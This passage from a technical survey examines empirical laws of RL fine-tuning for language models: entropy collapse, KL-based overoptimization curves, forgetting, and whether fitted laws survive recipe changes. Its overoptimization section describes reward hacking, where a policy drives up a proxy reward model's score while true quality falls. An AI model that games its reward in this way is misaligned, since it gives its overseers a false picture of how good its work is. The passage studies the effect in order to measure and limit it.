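The good fit is also weak evidence that reward rises at the expense of entropy. Suppose entropy $H$ falls as $e^{-t}$ with training time $t$, and reward $R$ rises as $0.60 - 0.34\,e^{-t}$ for unrelated reasons. The two would fit $R = 0.60 - 0.34H$ exactly, even though neither affects the other. Testing whether reward depends on losing entropy requires keeping entropy from falling and measuring what happens to reward.

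### Why entropy falls

Cui and colleagues also explained the fall itself, building on a derivation by Jiacai Liu. A language model gives each token $v$ a score $z_v$, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities:

$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Suppose one update changes each logit by a small amount $\delta_v$.

1. Let $\bar\delta = \sum_u p_u \delta_u$ be the average change. The probability of token $v$ changes by about $p_v(\delta_v - \bar\delta)$, so a token gains probability only if its logit rises by more than the average.
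2. Put these changes into $H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$. The changes in probability add up to zero, which removes one term and leaves

$$\Delta H \approx -\sum_v p_v\,(\delta_v - \bar\delta)\,\log p_v$$

3. This sum is a covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together:

$$\Delta H \approx -\,\text{Cov}\big(\log p_v,\; \delta_v\big)$$

4. The training algorithm determines $\delta_v$. For a policy with a separate logit for every token in every context, an idealised method called the natural policy gradient changes each logit by $\eta A_v$, the learning rate times the advantage. Then

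$$\Delta H \approx -\,\eta\,\text{Cov}\big(\log p_v,\; A_v\big)$$

The ordinary policy gradient changes the logit by $\eta\, p_v A_v$ instead, so $p_v A_v$ takes the place of $A_v$.

Suppose a policy gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and only the likely one earns a reward of 1. The average reward is 0.9, so the advantages are 0.1 and −0.9, and the covariance is 0.198. With $\eta = 0.1$, the formula predicts that entropy falls by 0.020. In the exact calculation, it falls by 0.019, from 0.325 to 0.306. If only the unlikely token earns the reward, the covariance changes sign and entropy rises to 0.345.

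Entropy therefore falls when the tokens a model already favours also tend to earn the reward. This is common after pretraining, since a model is more often right where it is confident. In a run with Qwen2.5-7B, Cui and colleagues found that the covariance stayed positive throughout and roughly tracked the loss of entropy. It was larger on easy prompts than on hard ones.

### Two remedies

A few tokens contribute most of the covariance. At the first training step of Qwen2.5-7B, the average contribution per token was 0.003, but the top 0.02% of tokens averaged 5.65. Cui and colleagues designed two methods that act only on these tokens.

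- Clip-Cov picks a random few of the high-covariance tokens, about 0.02% of all tokens, and drops them from the update.
- KL-Cov takes the tokens with the highest covariance, 0.2% of the total for a 7B model and 0.02% for a 32B model, and penalises moving their probabilities away from those of the policy that wrote the answer.

Compared with plain GRPO, KL-Cov raised average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks by 2.0 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 6.4 points for Qwen2.5-32B. The larger model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 21.8% to 36.8%. Within a month, the open-source training framework verl included both methods, and its *Recipe* (2025) provides ready-made commands for them.

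Older remedies did not work as well. A bonus for high entropy had little effect at small weights and made entropy explode at a large one. At an intermediate weight it kept entropy stable but did not improve accuracy. A KL penalty towards the starting model also stabilised entropy, but accuracy fell.

These experiments conflict with the idea that a model trades entropy for reward. When plain GRPO had lost nearly all its entropy, the KL-Cov run still had more than ten times as much and was more accurate. On a single curve with fixed constants, more entropy always means less reward. Cui and colleagues acknowledged that they saw no relationship between performance and the entropy levels they had set. Their law described runs in which nobody controlled entropy, and it stopped holding once somebody did, a problem economists call the Lucas critique.

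### Holding entropy at its starting level

Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, directly tested the trade-off between entropy and reward. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on about 17,000 mathematics problems. The model's entropy before training was 0.366. In one run they added an entropy bonus that acted only while entropy was below this value. The bonus grew at every step with entropy below 0.366 and shrank at every step with entropy above it.

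In the controlled run, entropy dropped sharply at first, then recovered and fluctuated around the threshold, while accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising. Accuracy in the uncontrolled run rose quickly, then levelled off at a lower value.

By a rough calculation, the controlled run scored about 20 percentage points higher than the law predicts. In the uncontrolled run, AIME accuracy rose from 10.0% to 31.4% while entropy fell from 0.366 to 0.018. A curve of the form $-a\,e^H + b$ through those two points gives 14% at an entropy of 0.309, where the controlled run ended, but that run scored 34.0%.

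The table gives average single-attempt accuracy as a percentage. The last two columns show the rank correlation between entropy and accuracy across versions of each model that Jin and colleagues trained in different ways.

| Benchmark | Before training | Uncontrolled | Entropy held | Correlation, Qwen | Correlation, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 10.0 | 31.4 | 34.0 | 0.42 | −0.09 |
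| AIME 2025 | 3.8 | 14.9 | 18.7 | 0.05 | −0.35 |
| MATH500 | 43.8 | 72.1 | 74.0 | 0.09 | −0.03 |
| AMC 2023 | 30.0 | 75.4 | 68.5 | −0.13 | 0.03 |
| Minerva Math | 14.4 | 31.1 | 31.7 | −0.15 | −0.49 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 3.6 | 12.4 | 6.3 | −0.89 | −0.54 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 22.7 | 29.8 | 29.7 | 0.63 | −0.83 |

If all these versions lay on one entropy–reward curve, every correlation would be close to −1. Most are weak, and the IF-Eval correlation is strongly positive for Qwen but strongly negative for Llama. The Llama figures come from only six trained versions, so they are imprecise.

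The controlled run is a clear counterexample to the general rule that gains in reward require a matching loss of entropy, but it doesn't establish that keeping entropy high usually helps. The run did better on four of the five mathematics benchmarks, but it was seven points worse on AMC and scored half as much on LiveCodeBench. Its lead on AIME 2024 amounts to less than one of the thirty questions. The test used a single 7B model trained only on mathematics. Jin and colleagues repeated much of their other analysis on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but not this experiment.

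The same study compared Clip-Cov and KL-Cov with plain GRPO on the five mathematics benchmarks, and neither reproduced the gains in single-attempt accuracy. Clip-Cov matched GRPO's average of 45.0%, and KL-Cov scored 43.5%. Both raised Pass@64 from GRPO's 71.3%, Clip-Cov to 75.8% and KL-Cov to 74.4%. Dropping the same number of tokens at random from those with positive advantages gave an average accuracy of 44.9% and a Pass@64 of 73.1%. Choosing tokens by covariance kept entropy higher than choosing them at random, but it made little difference to single-attempt accuracy.

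### Which updates raise entropy

Work in 2026 moved from the level of entropy to the direction in which each update pushes it. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, started from a change to a single logit and extended the result to GRPO's update. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, derived the effect of one sampled token. If the token has probability $p$ and advantage $A$, then

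$$\Delta H \approx \eta A \Big[ -p\,(H + \log p) + \sum_v p_v^2\,(H + \log p_v) \Big]$$

For the policy with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the bracket is −0.04 for the likely token and +0.36 for the unlikely one. Rewarding the likely token lowers entropy slightly, and rewarding the unlikely one raises it a lot. Penalising either has the opposite effect.

Zhang and colleagues argue that collapse is easier to trigger than to reverse because a policy samples its likely tokens more often, but frequency alone cannot fully explain this. If one of two tokens is nine times as likely as the other, the policy samples it nine times as often, but each sample has only a ninth of the effect. When both tokens have the same advantage, the effects therefore cancel on average, and the same is true for any number of tokens. Entropy falls steadily only if likely tokens earn higher advantages, so the explanation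 still depends on the covariance.

The researchers also trained a model using only the updates that raise entropy, and it kept exploring but learned less. When they used only the updates that lower entropy, reward rose early and then stalled. Their own method keeps both types and adjusts how much weight each gets during training.

The derivations so far treat each token's logit as separately adjustable, which is not true of a real network. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, dropped this assumption and obtained

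$$\Delta H \approx -\,\alpha\;\mathbb{E}_{v,w}\Big[A_v\,\big(\log p_w - \overline{\log p}\big)\; g_v \cdot g_w\Big]$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $v$ and $w$ are two tokens drawn independently from the policy, and $g_v$ is the gradient of $\log p_v$. The product $g_v \cdot g_w$ measures how much an update to one token moves the other. If it is zero for every pair of different tokens, only the effect of each token on itself remains, and the result is close to the simpler formula. *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (2026) also does without separate logits, and gives bounds on the change in entropy instead of a covariance.

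Petrenko and colleagues, mostly at Apple, found that numerical rounding causes part of the entropy collapse. Common training software rounds log-probabilities to 16 bits before it computes the ratio between the new and old policies. The rounding errors are positive as often as negative, but converting the logarithms back to a ratio gives the positive errors more weight. For example, errors of +0.1 and −0.1, which are larger than real ones, multiply the ratio by 1.105 and 0.905, which average 1.005. Because the ratio is slightly too high on average, promising rare tokens reach the upper clipping limit too soon, and penalised tokens reach the lower limit too late. Both effects reduce entropy. Keeping the model's outputs in full precision removes the bias, so a law fitted to collapsing runs may partly reflect how the software rounds.

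High entropy could come from sampling unusual answers or from the weight that training gives them. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Distribution-Centric Policy Optimization Dominates Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off* by adding a term to GRPO's objective. In one run, they took ordinary samples for this term but weighted the tokens as if they came from a flatter, more random version of the policy. In another, they sampled from the flatter version and weighted the tokens back to the ordinary one. Entropy stayed stable in the first run and collapsed in the second, so it depended on the weighting rather than on the unusual samples. A method based on this result scored about 20% higher than GRPO on average across seven benchmarks.

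### What failed and what survived

The trade between entropy and reward failed as a general rule. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) adds evidence from six training methods on Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Ranking the methods by entropy did not rank them by accuracy. GTPO drove entropy close to zero early in training, yet scored 61.0% and 71.0% on MATH500 at the two sizes, against 63.8% and 71.8% for GRPO. The gap was larger in Pass@64, where GTPO scored 85.6% and 89.6% and GRPO scored 93.0% at both sizes. Each result comes from a single run, so small differences are weak evidence.

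Petrenko and colleagues even found the opposite relation, with higher test accuracy at checkpoints that had greater cumulative entropy. Part of this is automatic, because cumulative entropy grows with training time and accuracy usually does too. Their comparison between algorithms avoids this problem, and the methods whose entropy collapsed early did significantly worse.

The fit for uncontrolled runs still holds within the limits that Cui and colleagues set, and *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) still cites it as a predictable relationship. The fit may not extend to agents that use tools over many turns. *PaperGuide* (2026), which trains small models to read research papers, reports that the assumed link between entropy and performance does not apply to its task, partly because tool outputs add uncertainty.

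Yu and colleagues also provide a possible reason for the fit that involves no trade. They split average entropy by whether the answer was correct:

$$H = p_+ H_+ + (1 - p_+)\,H_-$$

Here $p_+$ is the share of correct answers, and $H_+$ and $H_-$ are the average entropies of correct and wrong ones. Wrong answers had higher entropy in all 12 models tested, and in 10 of them the difference was statistically clear among answers to the same questions. Suppose correct answers have an entropy of 0.2 and wrong ones 0.4. If the success rate rises from 30% to 70%, average entropy falls from 0.34 to 0.26 even though neither type of answer has changed. In that case, higher reward causes lower entropy. This effect could contribute to the curve, but it cannot account for a fall to nearly zero, which requires the entropy of both types to drop.

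The covariance identity has also held up, though one of its two versions matches real runs better than the other. Yu and colleagues tested the general version, which uses the actual changes in the logits. Over 44 intervals between saved checkpoints, it correctly predicted the direction of the entropy change 42 times and accounted for 94% of the variation in its size. Jin and colleagues tested the version that replaces logit changes with advantages, and found only weak correlations with the entropy change from step to step. They suspect the optimiser is the cause, because the derivation assumes plain gradient steps, while AdamW rescales each parameter's step using its past gradients.

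The general version holds for any training method that makes small changes to the logits, because it is close to pure calculus. But anyone who knows how the logits changed can also measure the new entropy directly, so this version is more useful for explaining a change in entropy than for forecasting one. Forecasting requires the version with advantages, which depends on the optimiser and the rest of the recipe.

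## Predicting gains and losses from distance to the starting model

Another group of laws replaces entropy with the policy's KL divergence from the starting model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used this distance to predict when training against an imperfect reward model stops helping and starts to do harm. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, used it to predict how much of its old skill a model loses while learning a new task.

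### A reward model in place of people

When reward hacking goes far enough, real quality falls while the score from the learned reward model, the proxy, keeps rising. This is called reward overoptimization. Measuring it with human raters would require ratings of answers from many stages of many runs, which is expensive. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold model", and treated its scores as the truth.

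1. The gold model scored 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers marked the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred.
2. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these preferences.
3. They optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score of its answers.

For the optimisation they used either PPO, with no KL penalty, or best-of-n sampling, which involves no training. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers to a prompt and the software keeps the one with the highest proxy score. This selection shifts the distribution of answers by an amount that depends only on n:

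$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

For 1,000 answers the divergence is 5.9, and for 60,000 it is 10.0.

Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence, and let $R$ be the gain in gold score over the starting policy. The researchers found that

$$R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the early gain, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the proxy's errors cancel it. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks where its slope is zero, at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the peak is at $d = e \approx 2.72$. The proxy score was harder to model, but it eventually grew roughly linearly with $d$, so the table sets it equal to $d$.

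| $d$ | KL divergence | Proxy score | True reward, reinforcement learning | True reward, best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.00 | 1.31 | 0.00 |
| 2.72 | 7.4 | 2.72 | 1.36 | −0.98 |
| 4 | 16 | 4.00 | 1.23 | −4.00 |
| 7.39 | 54.6 | 7.39 | 0.00 | −19.9 |

The proxy score rises steadily down the table, even though reinforcement learning has lost all its real improvement by the last row. The table uses the same constants for both methods only for illustration. In the experiments, each method had its own constants, and reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n both to improve and to overoptimise.

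The peak's position is sensitive to the constants. If an engineer estimates $\beta$ as 0.45 when its true value is 0.5, the predicted peak moves from a divergence of 7.4 to 11.5. But the curve is flat near its top, so stopping at 11.5 would give a reward only about 3% below the best. A team could use such an estimate to set a KL budget. According to Lambert, the first project to apply RLHF to language models already used a target divergence, with a controller that raised or lowered the KL penalty to stay near it.

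Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it held when they tested it at up to 60,000. This sixtyfold increase in sampling extended $d$ by only 30%. They chose the reinforcement-learning formula because the alternatives they tried fitted and extrapolated worse, but that formula cannot hold near the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

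For reinforcement learning, one value of $\alpha$ worked for every proxy size and $\beta$ changed smoothly with the logarithm of proxy size, which made it possible to predict the peak for different proxies. The effect of the amount of preference data was less regular. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same divergence. A KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given distance and acted much like stopping early.

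The formula also suggests that collecting fresh preferences and retraining the proxy during the run would help. If the constants stay the same and the distances add together, splitting a run into $k$ rounds adds $\beta d \log k$ to the true reward. In the example, four rounds would raise the reward at $d = 2.72$ from 1.36 to 3.24. The researchers did not test this, and they expected the formula to fail if the rounds were too short.

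### Other methods, other judges

DPO overoptimises too, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with human-written ones. As KL divergence grew, the models' win rate rose and then fell. With loose KL constraints, performance peaked after only a quarter of one pass through the data.

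Gao's reinforcement-learning formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$, the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well. The data therefore support a curve that rises and then falls as $d$ grows, but give little support for the logarithm in Gao's formula. Model size also mattered more than it had for Gao's policies, and the smallest model overoptimised almost immediately. One possible reason is that in DPO the policy is also the reward model, so a small policy is also a weak reward model.

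Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, returned to the part that Gao's group had found irregular, the amount of preference data. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and their proxies 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons $M$ from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with each proxy. Their theory gives, roughly,

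$$\text{best achievable gain} \;\propto\; \sqrt{\min\{K,\; \log M\}}$$

where $K$ is the KL budget. The square root comes from choosing among random draws. The largest of $n$ draws from a bell curve grows roughly as $\sqrt{2\log n}$, and best-of-n uses a divergence of about $\log n$. The formula also implies that a team should raise its KL budget only with the logarithm of its data. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the achievable gain by about 40%.

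For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ had an $R^2$ of 0.992, against 0.803 for $\sqrt{M}$ and 0.571 for $M$. But $\log M$ reached 0.990, and it did slightly better than $\sqrt{\log M}$ when added noise flipped about a third of the labels. For the larger proxies, $\sqrt{\log M}$ had a clearer advantage. These experiments used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers that imitates KL-regularised training. Neither method trains a policy, so the experiments do not test the logarithm in Gao's reinforcement-learning formula.

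*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), despite its title, plots gold scores against KL divergence without fitting a law to them. All of these studies also use a model in place of a human judge. Rafailov and colleagues note that overoptimization appears in user studies too, but that does not show that human ratings follow the same curve. Gao and colleagues pointed out that their design leaves out any gap between the labels people give and what they actually want, and Aouad and colleagues still listed human preferences as future work in September 2026. The question is less pressing for RLVR because verifiable rewards are, in Lambert's judgement, much less prone to overoptimization.

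### Forgetting old skills

Training a model on a new task can damage abilities it already had, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues compared how much forgetting reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning cause. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use, and a robot-control model to pick up a can. The reinforcement learning used GRPO with no KL penalty. For each method, they trained dozens of models with different settings, then measured performance on the new task and on unrelated benchmarks.

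At equal performance on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved old skills much better. The difference was largest in mathematics, where even small gains from supervised fine-tuning came with a sharp loss elsewhere. The researchers proposed that a single curve covers both methods:

$$\text{forgetting} \approx f\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{new task}}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)\big]\Big)$$

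where $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $\pi$ is the trained one and $f$ is a quadratic. The formula uses only prompts from the new task, so an engineer could estimate forgetting without testing every old skill.

The best evidence comes from a toy network that learned to recognise handwritten digits and items of clothing. The researchers then trained it further to tell even digits from odd ones, and measured how much it forgot about clothing. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so many different policies could be fully accurate. The quadratic predicted forgetting with an $R^2$ of 0.96, and supervised runs with two different labelling schemes fell on the same curve. Changes in weights or internal activations predicted forgetting much less well, with an $R^2$ between 0.34 and 0.58.

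For the language models, $R^2$ was 0.71. The researchers attribute the scatter to measurement noise and point out that the errors average zero. But any quadratic fitted by ordinary least squares has errors that average zero on the data used to fit it, so a zero average doesn't rule out a missing cause. Lambert's lecture quotes only 0.96, the figure for the toy network.

Further experiments tested whether distance matters more than the training method. For the digit task, the researchers could calculate which correct labels lay closest to the starting model's own predictions. Supervised training on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. The researchers also trained a model to imitate the outputs of one trained with reinforcement learning, and it showed the same balance of learning and forgetting as the model it imitated.

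### Why reinforcement learning stays close

The researchers call their explanation "RL's Razor". They argue that among the policies that solve a new task, reinforcement learning tends to find one close to the starting model, because it learns from answers the model already gives. To check this, they compared four methods on science questions. The two that sampled from the current policy stayed closer to the starting model and forgot less than the two that used fixed data, with or without penalties for wrong answers.

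Suppose a model gives two correct answers probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, and wrong answers the remaining 0.6. The always-correct policy closest to this starting model keeps the ratio between the two correct answers, giving them probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. Its KL divergence from the starting model is 0.92. A policy trained on a dataset that contains only the rarer correct answer ends up with a divergence of 2.30.

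Shenfeld and colleagues prove that policy gradients reach the closest solution, but only under idealised conditions that neural networks do not generally meet. In this example, an ordinary gradient step of size 1 on the scores raises the ratio between the correct answers from 3 to about 3.4, because the more likely answer gains more. Real training should therefore end somewhat further from the starting model than the minimum, which fits the finding that supervised training on the closest labels did better.

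### Tests and counterexamples

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because it trains on the model's own current answers. In most of the paper's tests, GRPO preserved old skills about as well without a KL penalty as with one. But the link between KL divergence and forgetting was weaker, with a correlation of 0.52 across all models, methods and tasks. The table shows results for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct after training on general-knowledge questions (MMLU) or an arithmetic puzzle (Countdown).

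| Training task | Method | KL divergence | Average loss on other tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Supervised, starting model's own correct answers | 39.3 | 34.6 |
| MMLU | Supervised, answers from a 70B model | 48.4 | 28.9 |
| MMLU | GRPO | 4.1 | 0.3 |
| Countdown | Supervised, starting model's own correct answers | 796.7 | 25.3 |
| Countdown | Supervised, answers from a 70B model | 1,254.7 | 24.2 |
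| Countdown | GRPO | 70.6 | −0.6 |

Within each task, GRPO moved least and forgot least, as the Razor predicts. But between the two supervised methods, the one that moved further forgot slightly less. Distance predicts forgetting poorly across tasks. GRPO on Countdown moved further than any of the MMLU models and forgot nothing. If a curve relates distance to forgetting, it has to be fitted separately for each task.

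In Shenfeld and colleagues' theory, removing the wrong answers from the starting model's outputs gives the always-correct policy closest to that model, so training on the remaining answers should cause little forgetting. Here it caused severe forgetting. The trained model's large measured divergence from the starting model explains part of this. Training on a model's own correct answers evidently does not guarantee that it stays close to where it started, at least with up to five sampled answers per prompt and a high learning rate. When Chen and colleagues sampled new answers from the latest model before each pass through the data, supervised training caused little or no forgetting.

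*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) reports a more direct conflict. The researchers trained the same 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on science questions, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with reinforcement learning. After reinforcement learning, the model had a larger KL divergence from the original than after supervised fine-tuning alone, yet it kept more of its old skills. It also kept more of the original circuit, the attention heads that the model relied on for the task (about 68%, against 52%). The study covers only one small model, and it measures divergence on the old tasks, whereas the Razor's formula uses the new task. The result still counts against the general idea that a model closer to the original keeps more of its old skills.

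A third challenge comes from *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which argues that divergence on a new task can stand in for forgetting only if the old and new tasks are similar. In its experiments, models that handle images and text were trained on five recent tasks in sequence. With GRPO, a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 59.3% on each task just after learning it, but 48.5% by the end of the sequence. Supervised fine-tuning fell further, from 62.8% to 40.3%. These losses do not contradict the Razor, which predicts forgetting whenever a model moves far enough. The paper's own method, which protects the parameters that moved most during earlier tasks, ended at 67.3%. Its divergence on old tasks was much lower than that of GSPO, the best standard method in the comparison.

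Theory supports them on this point. *TMS* (2026) proves that a model's average score on a set of prompts, on a scale from 0 to 1, can change by at most the average of $\sqrt{2 D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ on those same prompts. This bound covers old skills only if researchers measure the divergence on old-task prompts, and it is not useful once the divergence exceeds 0.5. No comparable bound links divergence on new-task prompts to losses on old tasks, and Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet explain why one should cause the other.

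Other papers explain why supervised training and reinforcement learning differ in how much they cause forgetting, without relying on total distance. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows in a simple linear model that supervised training can cause forgetting even when every example is correct, because it also teaches the style of the examples. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) models old and new behaviour as separate clusters of answers and finds that reinforcement learning barely disturbs the old cluster when the two are far enough apart.

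### Equal distance, different behaviour

KL divergence reduces a change with many parts to one number. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) explains that the divergence of a whole answer is the expected sum of the divergences at its tokens. A total of 10 over 1,000 tokens could come from 0.01 at every token, which might be a slight change of tone, or from 2 at each of five tokens that decide the result. Longer answers also tend to have larger totals, which may be one reason figures from different tasks are hard to compare.

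KL divergence also does not measure the direction of the change. Suppose a model gives four answers equal probability, and two of them are right. One trained policy gives the right pair a total probability of 0.9, and another gives the wrong pair 0.9. Both have a KL divergence of 0.37 from the starting model, but their accuracies are 90% and 10%.

Real systems show less extreme versions of this. In *CriticHack* (2026), robot policies trained on different reward signals ended at nearly the same distance from their starting policy but performed differently. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that the further safety training moved a model, up to a limit, the safer the model was after later fine-tuning on something else. Distance can even stop tracking progress within one run, as in a GRPO run that Lambert describes, where the divergence rose and then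 fluctuated while the reward kept climbing.

Gao and colleagues raised this objection themselves, noting that some changes to a policy increase its KL divergence without affecting any reward, while a small, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour a great deal. They concluded that KL divergence works for tracking one optimisation method but not for comparing methods. When they plotted gold score against proxy score instead, reinforcement learning and best-of-n looked much more alike. Their law can still work because, under a fixed method and reward, the policy keeps changing in much the same direction, so distance roughly measures progress. A new reward or algorithm may change the policy in a different direction.

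The order of the two policies also matters. Gao's law uses the divergence of the trained policy from the starting one, and the Razor's formula uses the reverse. According to *Drift-Constrained Optimization* (2026), the two nearly agree for small changes but can differ for larger ones. In the earlier example with two correct answers, suppose training cuts the probability of a wrong answer from 1% to 0.1%. Gao's version rises only from 0.86 to 0.91, while the Razor's rises from 2.1 to 3.5. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) points out that the theory behind the Razor uses one order while its measurements usually use the other, and gives a matching result for policies with equal success rates. A team that reuses a KL limit from another experiment therefore has to use the same order, prompts and unit (per token or per answer).

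## Whether the laws outlast the methods they were fitted on

The argument for measured laws starts from how fast training methods change, but that change can also make the laws obsolete. Once engineers replace a recipe, a curve fitted to it may be no more useful than a convergence proof for an algorithm nobody runs. The curve may even be less useful, because a proof includes its assumptions and remains true of the old algorithm, while nothing in a fitted curve shows when someone has applied it to the wrong recipe.

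### The Lucas critique

Economists had this argument in the 1970s, when governments were forecasting with large systems of equations whose constants came mostly from past correlations. In 1976 Robert Lucas argued that such systems could not predict the effects of a new policy, because the correlations depended on the policies in force when economists collected the data.

The standard example is the link between inflation and output. Past data showed that higher inflation went with higher output and employment. In Lucas's account, output responds only to inflation that people did not expect:

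$$y = \alpha\,(\pi - \pi^e)$$

Here $y$ is output above its normal level, in percent, $\pi$ is inflation and $\pi^e$ is expected inflation. Suppose $\alpha = 0.5$ and people have long expected 2% inflation. The historical data then lie on the line $y = 0.5\pi - 1$. A government that trusts this line raises inflation to 6% and expects output to be 2% above normal. Once people expect 6%, the extra output is zero. The true relation, including $\alpha$, stays the same. The line fails because its constant, −1, depends on expected inflation, which the new policy changed.

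Lucas's conclusion requires only that a fitted constant depends on something the intervention changes. It can therefore apply to training even though a language model does not form expectations about its engineers' plans, as his particular mechanism would require. The entropy law failed in this way once researchers kept entropy from falling. The ceiling in the ScaleRL curve could fail the same way, since it depends on the loss, the data and the numerical precision.

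The critique hardly affects a short-range forecast for an unchanged recipe, but it undermines a forecast for a new loss function. A good law may also become obsolete sooner, because engineers use it to find a better recipe and then abandon the one it describes.

### Refitting the constants

Defenders of measured laws can reply that a law may keep its form when the recipe changes, even if its constants change. Kepler's third law, for example, has the same form for Jupiter's moons as for the planets, but with a different constant. A team could then keep one formula, $R = f(C; c)$, and fit new constants $c$ to each recipe.

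If a law's formula is flexible, a good fit after re-estimating its constants for a new training recipe is weak evidence that the law has survived. Average reward usually rises and then levels off, and an S-curve with three or four adjustable constants can fit most data of that shape. Stronger evidence would be a formula that researchers chose before seeing any data from the new recipe, and whose forecasts beat both a rival formula with as many constants and a forecast of no further change. The constants should also vary in an orderly way, for example smoothly with model size, so that old recipes help to predict new ones.

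If each new recipe needs a new formula, the law hasn't outlasted the methods it was fitted on. The evidence so far is mixed. Tan and colleagues fitted the same formula to both Qwen and Llama models by changing the constants, which suggests that a formula can carry over to new models. But when Cheng and colleagues trained one base model with one algorithm on two partly different datasets, a different formula best predicted each run.

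Refitting must also take little compute. Suppose a full run takes 100,000 GPU-hours. If a team must complete half of it before the constants settle, the team can save at most the other half. If ten runs of 1,000 GPU-hours are enough, refitting takes a tenth as much compute, and the team can finish it before committing to the full run. When recipes change every few months, a law that predicts large runs from small ones is much more useful than one that predicts the end of a run from its first half.

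### Kaplan, Hoffmann and the size of models

Pretraining provides the best-known case of a law that researchers had to revise. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published power laws for a language model's loss and used them to work out how to spend a growing compute budget. The compute for a model with $N$ parameters and $D$ training tokens is roughly

$$C = 6ND$$

so a larger budget can pay for a larger model, more data, or some of each. Kaplan's group recommended putting most of it into the model, with $N$ growing as $C^{0.73}$. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model and data should grow at the same pace, each as $C^{0.5}$.

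| With 100 times the compute | Parameters | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's advice | 29 times as many | 3.5 times as many |
| Hoffmann's advice | 10 times as many | 10 times as many |

Hoffmann's group attributed much of the difference to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how the updates shrink during training. Kaplan's group had not matched the schedule to the length of each run, which made extra data look less valuable than it was. To test their advice, Hoffmann's group trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. It outperformed DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had four times as many parameters and used about the same compute.

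In one sense the law survived, since both groups fitted power laws and only the constants changed. But the change in one exponent reversed the practical advice, and in the two years between the papers several companies had trained very large models on relatively little text. A refit can therefore matter as much as a new law. The first law failed because its experiments held fixed a setting that should have varied with the budget, not because training methods had changed.

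*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* criticises both groups for fitting laws to observed data without checking the predictions at larger scales. The criticism is a little harsh on Hoffmann's group, which tested its advice about model size by training Chinchilla, though at only one compute budget. DeepSeek checked its own laws at larger scales in 2024, including those for learning rate and batch size.

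### Other base models: learning from random rewards

A law of fine-tuning should ideally hold for more than one family of models. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) showed in *Spurious Rewards* how badly a result can fail to transfer. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps under five different reward rules. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a widely used mathematics benchmark.

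| An answer earns a reward if | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| It is correct | 29.1 |
| It matches the model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| It matches a chosen wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 |
| It puts something in the required answer box | 13.8 |

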